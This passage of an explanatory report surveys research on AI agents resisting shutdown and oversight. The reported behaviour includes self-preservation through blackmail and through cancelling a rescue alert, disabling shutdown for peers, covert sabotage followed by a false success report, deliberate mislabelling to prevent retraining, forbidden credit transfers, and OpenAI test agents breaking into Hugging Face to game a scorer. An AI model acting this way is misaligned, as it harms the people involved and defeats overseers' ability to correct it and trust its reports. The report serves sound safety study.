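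The models that stopped most readily for a genuine request were also the easiest to stop with a planted one. To see why, suppose an agent's goals are exactly its operator's. Carrying on is worth −50 if a stop message is genuine and 100 if an outsider planted it, while stopping is always worth 0. If the agent gives every message a 0.5 chance of being genuine, carrying on has an expected value of 25, so it ignores them all, including those from its operator. If it puts the chance at 0.8, the expected value falls to −20, so it obeys them all, including the forgeries. Unless the agent can tell the messages apart, it can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. A signature check removes this conflict, for the same reason that information from the person at the switch helped the robot in the off-switch game.

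Models can partly tell genuine stop requests from planted ones, since a command in the middle of a data file is suspicious. DeepSeek stopped for 93 per cent of the unsigned genuine requests and 16 per cent of the planted ones, and Fable 5 stopped for 77 and 3 per cent. Gemini hardly distinguished between them, stopping for 96 and 81 per cent. These gaps are rough, because each model received only 32 planted requests, all using the overseer's emergency halt, the wording that models obeyed most often in the unsigned tests.

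The fall in Fable 5's failure rate from 23 per cent to zero suggests that it failed because it doubted the sender. The protocol may also have helped by telling the model in advance that an operator might stop it, much as clearer instructions helped in the maths test. Qwen seldom used the check and still failed in 11.7 per cent of tests where it was available. An electric utility is in danger if its agent obeys any stop message, because an outsider with access to one log file could then halt the grid programme. It is also in danger if the agent distrusts unsigned messages, because the agent may then ignore the operator in an emergency.

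### The reasons models give

A separate model sorted the explanations in the non-compliant responses. The main categories, as percentages of the failures on each source, were as follows.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
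| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

Kimi verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it. In another test, Kimi was told that its budget was nearly gone and that it had to stop all activity. It treated the order as a deadline, writing that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

These explanations sound like the grid agent's reasoning, but a model's explanation of its behaviour may not be the cause of that behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test for this. A model advises on whether to replace one AI system with another, first in the role of the system in service and then in the role of the candidate. The facts are the same both times, so the advice should be too. Models that reversed their advice to favour their own role tended to invent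 risks of replacement, such as integration problems, when they were in service, and to dismiss the same risks when they were the candidate. The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than two per cent better, which left the most room for argument. A model that calls a stop request suspicious may likewise be justifying something it was going to do anyway.

### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that do not

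Changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes is a more reliable way to find a cause. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running through a budget shortfall. It can scale services down and request an extension, or it can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to submit a job under somebody else's account, override a maintenance pause, or interfere with the controls that are about to shut down the agent's machine. Some of the shortcuts serve classic instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, while others are ordinary rule-breaking included for comparison.

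Ten models did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per condition. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, about 5 per cent.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| As baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| As baseline, with a vague policy | 14 |
| As baseline, with the task described as critical | 4 |
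| Critical task, with the model's existence also at issue | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Comparing useful and useless shortcuts directly tests whether a model chooses them instrumentally. A model might take a shortcut because it misread the policy, because the tool was available, or because it had seen similar behaviour in its training data. In each case, it would take a useless shortcut about as often as a useful one. If it takes the shortcut because it helps with the task, it should stop when the shortcut no longer helps. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues permitted the shortcut in both conditions and varied only its usefulness. When the shortcut was useless, the rate at which models took it was 7.6 percentage points lower, almost zero. This is good evidence that the models choose shortcuts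 for what they achieve. It does not show that they would break a rule for the same reason, since neither condition required breaking one.

That evidence comes from the runs in which the official procedure could not complete the task, where use of the forbidden shortcut rose from 1.9 to 17.6 per cent. In terms of the grid example, blocking the procedure made the sixth premise true, because no other course now served the goal as well. A later audit confirmed 83 cases in which the models took a shortcut for the sake of the task. They had tried the permitted way first in 74 of these cases, and in 69 they had opened the relevant policy before acting.

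In one blocked budget task, the permitted measures left a shortfall of 500 credits. GPT-5.5 reported that it needed finance approval and left the task incomplete, while GLM-5.1 took the credits from the other team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. Some models also misdescribed their actions. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent long-term planning against the users, and do not treat these false statements as proof of deliberate deception.

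Describing the task as critical had no effect, and adding that the model's existence was at stake had almost none. This goes against the simple arithmetic of the grid example, in which a more valuable programme makes removal more attractive. Stakes may not affect the models' behaviour in the way the formula assumes, or a sentence in a prompt may not make a simulated task matter more. The comparison was between four cases and four others, so it could also have missed a small effect.

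The tendency varied greatly between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three most tempting tasks, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Three changes each cut this to four: reminding the models of the policy, putting a more specific rule in the prompt, and giving them an approved way to report that the route was blocked, which counted as completing the task. The last change gave the models an acceptable way to succeed, much as persuasion did for the grid agent, although one run used the shortcut first and filed the report afterwards.

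### How rare is resistance in realistic settings?

Hopman, Elstner and colleagues studied self-preservation, resource acquisition and goal protection in *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (2026). Scheming here means covertly pursuing a goal that users did not give the model. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Hopman's team found low rates of scheming in realistic settings, but short additions to the prompt encouraging the model to act on its own initiative could change its behaviour considerably.

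Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down*, reports a similar result from a Google DeepMind study published in early March 2026, apparently the same work. Prompts that stressed the importance of the goal had produced much of the scheming in earlier experiments. Without such language, the rate of scheming fell almost to zero, and the researchers noted that businesses almost never write such prompts.

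This is reassuring about current products, and it agrees with the low rates in *ShutdownMod* and in the baseline condition of *Instrumental Choices*. But Hopman and colleagues looked for models covertly pursuing their own goals, while the other two studies counted models openly disobeying to complete an assigned task, so one cannot average their rates. The blocked-route result also came from prompts without special encouragement. The pressure came from the workspace, and blocked routes are common in real workspaces.

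### Models that protect other models

In most of these tests, resistance helped the model finish its job. But in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) found that models protected another AI system at the expense of their assigned work. At a fictional company, a model had to evaluate a second model's performance or manage the files that contained the second model. If the first model did its job faithfully, the company would shut the second one down. No prompt asked the first model to prevent the shutdown.

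All seven models that Kahn lists nevertheless protected the other model from shutdown at significant rates, by inflating scores, disabling shutdown mechanisms or copying it to a different server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the files recorded a good working relationship with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it.

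Some models also protected themselves more when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials with another model and 1 per cent of trials alone. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found even larger increases in a separate experiment, from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed that models favour their peers, and do so more after good cooperation, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, they also got different results, possibly because Google had altered the model, so the figure of 99.7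 per cent may describe a version that no longer exists.

The replication also replaced the second model with a human employee who would lose their job after a poor evaluation. The models protected the person about as strongly as they had protected the AI system, so special loyalty among AI systems is an unlikely explanation. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that the team does not know the cause. The team's possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real preference for preservation.

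Instrumental convergence explains this behaviour poorly, because saving another model doesn't help a model carry out its evaluation. A concern about harm, carried too far, would explain it better. Thorstad expects scruples of this kind to keep AI systems safe, but if this explanation is right, an excess of them can lead a model to work against the people in charge. A power company that used one model to supervise the agent running its grid could get favourable reports on an agent it ought to switch off. If the supervising model refused openly, as Haiku did, the company would at least know that something was wrong, whereas an inflated score would leave it with no apparent reason to intervene.

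## Simulated agents able to remove the person who can stop them

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London about a simulated drone that killed its operator. According to PolitiFact's account of the talk, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and the operator gave the final instruction. Training had reinforced destroying the sites, so when the operator said no, the drone attacked the operator. After its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to hold it back.

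No such simulation had taken place. On 2 June the Society published a correction in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. According to The War Zone, he added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated", and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, but its reasoning is worth examining.

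Suppose the drone scores 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator forbids strikes on four of the ten sites. Obeying earns 60 points. Killing the operator would earn 100, so the trainers subtract 1,000 for that. Destroying the tower still earns 100, because the penalty covers only the killing. If the trainers penalise that too, the drone could jam its own radio, fly behind a hill, or fire before the operator has seen the target. Each new penalty rules out one method, but the drone can still gain the extra 40 points by any method that isn't penalised. This is why Soares and colleagues distrusted penalties for interference, and why Thornley doubted that training against known methods would cover the unknown ones.

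Attacking the tower also helps the drone only if it may fire when it receives no message from the operator. If the weapon stays locked until an authenticated "yes" arrives, a drone that destroys the tower scores nothing. To score, it would have to forge an approval or trick the operator into giving one. This default defeats every method that works by cutting the operator off, including those the designers never thought of.

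### An email assistant that knows a secret

Two years later, experiments tested language models on a similar choice. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The passage that drew most attention, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes a test in which Anthropic gave the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The prompt also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the scenario left the model two real options, blackmail or going offline, and that Anthropic said it generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself when it had any.

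A month later Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in situations of this kind. In the blackmail scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages on its own. Its instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the inbox that an executive named Kyle is about to have it wiped, and that Kyle is having an affair.

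The team separately varied two sources of conflict: a threat to the model, such as replacement, and a clash between its assigned goal and the company's new direction. Either alone could lead models to act harmfully. When the team removed both, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. With both present, leading models blackmailed Kyle in 65 to 96 per cent of runs, VentureBeat reported. The rates for five of them follow.

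| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the kind of reasoning that led to blackmail. The model writes that its primary goal is to serve American interests, that being decommissioned would stop it from doing so, and that the affair is its most effective leverage. It then writes that using the affair could count as blackmail, but that the stakes are high enough to justify it.

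This scenario closely follows the argument about the grid agent. The wipe is nearly certain, so with the earlier figures of 100 for the finished job and 5 for the attempt, an agent without scruples should try blackmail if it estimates the chance of success at more than 5 per cent. If it estimates an even chance, it will hold back only if it counts wronging Kyle as a loss of at least 45. The scenario supplies every premise of the argument except the fifth, that nothing else the agent values weighs heavily enough against the act, so it mainly tests how much weight the model gives to the person in its way.

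In a harsher scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room where heat and lack of oxygen will soon be fatal. An automatic alert would summon rescuers, but the model can cancel alerts, an ability the company gave it for dealing with false alarms. When the models faced both replacement and a conflict of goals, most cancelled the alert in at least some runs. The researchers described this setup as even more contrived than the blackmail scenario and did not think it a likely use of current AI. It is still the most literal case of removal in the experimental literature, since the model lets a person die to stop that person's decision from taking effect.

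The team also told models not to endanger people or use employees' private affairs as leverage. This reduced the harmful behaviour considerably but did not eliminate it. An explicit order to allow shutdown had a similarly partial effect in Palisade's tests, where Grok 4 disregarded it.

In another variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs it concluded were real and 6.5 per cent of those it concluded were tests. This suggests that tests can understate what a model would do in a real deployment. But the researchers did not assign these conclusions at random. Whatever led the model to conclude that a run was real may also have made it more likely to blackmail, so the belief alone may not explain the whole gap.

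### The objection that the model was acting

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers thought a chimpanzee named Nim was forming sentences, until one of them reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that tests of scheming can prompt models in the same way. They single out the blackmail study, in which, according to its own supplementary material, the story closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They conclude that the study shows models can behave this way but reveals little about how often they would do so in a less contrived setting.

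They also question what the behaviour means. A language model can play many roles, so a threat it writes as Alex may reveal nothing stable about the model, just as an actor's performance as a gangster doesn't show how the actor treats people offstage. And if the prompt gives the model a goal and a menacing way to achieve it, the model may just be following instructions when it acts that way. Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems might come to scheme, and want better evidence because they take that possibility seriously.

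This criticism applies much more strongly to some experiments than to the blackmail study. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tells the model that it is in a "scenario simulation", gives it exactly two choices, and has it write a "superficial thought" and an "inner thought", each with its own decision. A second model then counts the response as self-preserving if either decision protects the first model's existence. The format practically invites the model to write a virtuous superficial thought and a ruthless inner one, and a response that does so is counted as self-preserving.

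According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic stressed that the tests forced the models' choices by limiting their options. The researchers argued that similar results across developers pointed to a general risk and not to one company's methods. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these developers train their models on much the same books, films and forum posts, and if the models are imitating stories, they would probably imitate the same ones.

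The reply about limited options is stronger. Alex could always have let the replacement go ahead, which was acceptable. If an employee must either lose a job or blackmail a manager, we expect them to accept losing the job, and we don't excuse blackmail because there was no third choice. The narrow choice makes the 96 per cent figure useless as a forecast for real offices, but the model still failed to take the one acceptable option.

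The actor comparison has its own limit, because actors know where the stage ends and their weapons are props. A model connected to a real mail server can send a real threat while playing a part, and knowing that it was in character would not help Kyle. If Summerfield and colleagues are right about role-play, the practical question is which real situations resemble the opening of a story about a cornered machine. Models behaved badly far less often in the more ordinary work settings of the previous section, which suggests that such situations are uncommon.

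### Calculation or imitation

Anthropic's explanation has since moved towards the critics'. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude 4's training had accidentally rewarded blackmail or whether its safety training had gaps, and they now think the gaps were mostly to blame. Nearly all of that safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so when the model was running an email account and was threatened, it fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on. On this account, it treats the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continues as an AI in such a story would.

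In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when it was given a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The name doesn't change what sabotage would achieve, so instrumental reasoning cannot explain the difference. The difference makes sense if the model behaves better when it plays the character that its safety training shaped.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, yet blackmail and similar behaviour became significantly less frequent. This fits the imitation account but does not prove it, because good examples might suppress a behaviour no matter what caused it.

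Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports experiments on an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as desperation and calm, then strengthened or weakened each pattern while the model worked. Without these changes, the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it. A moderate increase in "anger" also produced more blackmail, but after a large increase the model revealed the affair to the entire company. A furious character might do this, but it destroyed the model's leverage and was a poor way to avoid replacement. The researchers compare the model to a method actor and say the results do not show whether it feels anything.

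The original Opus 4 test also produced a result that goal-directed calculation alone does not easily explain. An agent guided only by its goals has no reason to resist a more capable replacement that shares them, yet Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs with such a replacement. It blackmailed more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values, so its goals had some influence, but most of the behaviour did not depend on that difference.

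In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a model's written reasoning lead to blackmail. They collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four open models. At each sentence, they had the model rewrite everything from that point on 100 times and compared the endings. Because a model often returns to an idea after dropping it, they paid special attention to rewrites in which the idea never came back.

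Declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four rewrites, and their absence barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned an action, such as emailing Kyle to make clear that the affair would come out, had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are probably justifications added to a decision the model reaches by spotting leverage and planning how to use it.

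This is evidence against the idea that the model states a drive to survive and then acts on it. It is weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, in which planning leads an agent to seek survival only as a means to its goals. The threat of replacement also stayed in the prompt, so the model still had a reason to want to survive after a sentence about survival was deleted.

Models behaved well when nothing threatened them or their goals, but this doesn't show whether they were reasoning instrumentally or acting out a story, because both explanations depend on a conflict. A better test uses an undramatic setting and changes what an action would achieve. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report one in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. A model reads a transcript in which another AI refuses an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and must label the AI "compliant" or "non-compliant"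 with the operator. The correct label is always "non-compliant". The researchers changed only what they told the model about how developers would use the label.

| What the model was told | Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label | Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" will train future models not to refuse | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| "Compliant" will train future models not to behave that way | 3.3% | 16.7% |

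The transcripts and the right answers were identical, so the difference comes from the consequence. These models gave false answers to stop a kind of behaviour they favoured from being trained away, and some of Opus 4.8's reasoning referred to future versions of itself. This resembles the goal protection that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and the models had no blackmail plot to imitate. Even with an option to decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7 per cent of cases under the first wording.

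The result is less general than it appears from the large percentages. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, which Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Under the first wording, GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1 per cent. Opus 4.8's accuracy also rose to 92.2 per cent under a stricter definition of compliance. Still, this is the clearest evidence in these studies that some models choose an action for its effect on what later models will value.

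A model may also combine imitation and calculation, taking its character from stories and then planning competently in that character. Most of the blackmail results fit this mixture better than either explanation alone. On this explanation, the behaviour is easier to change than it would be if it followed logically from having goals, because developers can change the character.

### Training it away

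In Anthropic's first attempt to do so, Kutasov and colleagues wrote scenarios resembling the tests, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did nothing wrong, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The table shows the model's average rate of misbehaviour over three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
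| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of those reasoned responses | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Examples of correct behaviour had little effect until they also included reasons. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the training examples show a person facing the dilemma and the model only giving advice. This training resembles the tests much less, yet it achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set. In a separate experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

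The difference between these methods matters because, as in the drone example, training against one kind of act can leave others in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training and scored zero on these tests. The training had partly taught Sonnet 4.5 to avoid one kind of act. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make a problem harder to detect without making it much smaller.

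A blackmail rate of zero can also mean that the model recognised the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that internal signals associated with fake and fictional material grew stronger during training and were active while the model read the blackmail emails. According to Lynch and colleagues, the model's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent when researchers later suppressed its internal representation of being tested. That is far below the rates of 2025, so recognition of the test seems to explain some of the improvement but not most of it.

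Anthropic withheld its full results on blackmail, murder and framing for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it was being tested, according to the system card passage quoted by Willison. With Opus 4.5, suppressing test awareness raised blackmail only slightly. Even so, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 system card that it no longer relied on these scenarios as its main evidence about this risk, because models so readily take them for tests. A well-known test becomes less informative as models learn to recognise it, so a low score on this one in late 2026 is weak evidence of safety.

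### Newer models and quieter methods

Researchers have therefore moved on to other scenarios. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motives, ability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. The product correlated strongly (0.84) with how often each model completed a harmful aim unnoticed in longer simulations. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although the two had similar abilities, and versions of Qwen that reasoned at length showed stronger misaligned motives than versions that did not. These results suggest that capability alone does not determine the risk. But the scores and the outcomes both come from simulations, so the correlation cannot show how well the product would predict behaviour in real use.

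Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in models from six developers. In one scenario, an AI company uses a model as a research agent. The agent has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its inner states. The project lead, Maya, has overruled the objection and restricted the agent's right to post about it. The experiment will start at ten that night.

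In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert Maya, who would restart it. It found that the program would load a file without checking its source, and it planted a version filled with zeros. The experiment ran for three hours and changed nothing. Gemini then reported that the experiment had completed successfully.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the ten other models never did in 200 runs, though many of them blocked or altered the experiment and told the team. Lynch and colleagues caution that they developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures are not a fair ranking of the models. Gemini mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, but it sabotaged the work covertly at similar rates whether or not it said so.

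Gemini bypasses Maya and makes her decision ineffective, although she keeps her title, her access and her right to decide. Nobody in this scenario loses a job, has a secret exposed or dies. Hamilton's drone could not destroy a tower without everyone noticing, whereas Gemini admits what it has done only when Maya asks, before releasing the new model, whether the run used the approved files.

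## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do it. The people whose decisions the agents got around were real, whereas researchers had invented the people in the blackmail and sabotage scenarios.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which came with a technical report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had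 exchanged.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, the agent is told of a flaw in a piece of software and has to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant each one to work alone, without internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its released products have, so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

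### From a note in May to disclosure in July

The agents' unauthorised messages began two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file, and left a note asking for it in a software store that OpenAI's agents shared. By the next day other agents were also using the store as a message board. According to OpenAI, agents had also reached the internet by 26 May from runs that should have had no access. An internal team noticed some of this around then, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know how significant the messages were.

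On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board. They advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic put the store out of service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and set up a fresh copy, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July.

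Late the next day, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a new way to leave messages and asked for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting, and about 1,200 eventually took part. On 9 July a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget took over the first agent's notes and began handing out assignments. Hundreds of agents worked on its projects.

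On 10 July an agent obtained the credentials of several Hugging Face users and shared them on the board. The agents entered Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July, and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began took part. The agents ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for other company systems. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

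Agents then turned to OpenAI's own research systems, and by 19 July they had gained administrator control of a group of its computers. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in, and OpenAI contacted the company as a customer the next day to find out whether its own data was affected. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and a day later they linked them to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

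### What the agents were after

Most of the agents already had their answers when they broke into Hugging Face, although at first it looked as if they had gone there to steal them. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the break-in that way the day after the disclosure.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, because the named flaw does not give access to the flag.

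The agents took about four hours to find an unintended way to get the flag for any task, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood member of the team. They could have handed in their answers then. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer, the automated system that marks the test, would also check how they had found the flag and fail them if they had used the wrong method. They therefore wanted to deceive the scorer or tamper with it, so they needed to know how it worked. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier runs that would give them clues.

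The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed on the first night. Breaking into another company did not raise their scores.

METR used an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
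| To find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the software under attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records, though the investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on solutions, calling the online search for them a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because in both the agents wanted a pass mark, and a record of an earlier run might have revealed both a solution and the scorer's methods.

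### Access for its own sake, almost

OpenAI also observed that some agents stopped reasoning about what would help with their own task and began gathering access, information and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers did not know exactly what it would find there. It reasoned that even records of failed attempts might contain something new, and that it had enough budget left to help others.

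This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, though it is a narrow example of convergence. The agents were attacking different software, but they were all trying to pass the same test, and nearly all were copies of one model.

The agents' attitude to their own survival only partly fits the theory. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing or end their run. A coordinator told one volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget, but it believed the scorer would fail it anyway for having seen the flag too early. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that values continuing to run only as a means to its goal should reason like this once the goal is out of reach.

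That explains why the agent gave up so little by stopping, but not why it acted to help the others. OpenAI had trained the research model on tasks where agents work together, and thinks the model carried the habit over to tasks where it was supposed to work alone. The grid agent in the first section had no such habit. If it had belonged to a group like this one, the utility would have had less to threaten it with. If its chance of finishing its programme had already fallen to 2 per cent, then with the earlier figures of 100 for the finished programme and 5 for the attempt, it would try to remove the operator at any chance of success above 7 per cent. If it also valued what the others would learn from its failure, that threshold would be lower still.

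### Whose authority the agents got around

| Who or what held the authority | What it covered | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's researchers | Whom the agents could contact, and which system they could attack | Bypassed the limits |
| Hugging Face's staff and users | Who could see private data and run commands | Bypassed them, and in a few cases misled them |
| The scorer, a program | Which answers would pass | Looked for ways to deceive it |
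| The owner of a private dataset | Whether to share the data | Considered an email asking for access, then decided against it |

The agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). Another admitted that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. The fifth of the six premises was only partly true, since the agents had scruples but these seldom stopped them.

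No agent warned a human. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. One decided that its task did not include reporting exposed credentials. Others saw no way to contact a person and did not try to find a way. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

The agents still asked for permission, but they asked one another instead of OpenAI's staff, who had lost none of their formal authority. They developed conventions for holding, vetoing and approving actions, and often respected them. OpenAI describes an agent that held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

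Deceiving people played a small part. METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about escaping human notice. The clearest exceptions were at Hugging Face, where agents submitted harmful code with harmless descriptions. When one agent proposed sending a misleading email to ask a Hugging Face user for access to a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into granting access), and the first agent obeyed.

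The finding that the agents seldom tried to deceive people is less certain than the rest. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, read most of them. METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and cannot rule out that it misled the investigators. OpenAI's researchers ran their own searches and had the same impression.

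Neither account describes an agent threatening or injuring anyone who could stop it. This is good news, but it is weak evidence of what the agents would have done if someone had been in their way, because they hardly seem to have expected that. Like the grid agent whose operator rarely intervenes, they had little reason to remove anybody. They expected the scorer to defeat them, and they directed their deception at it. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

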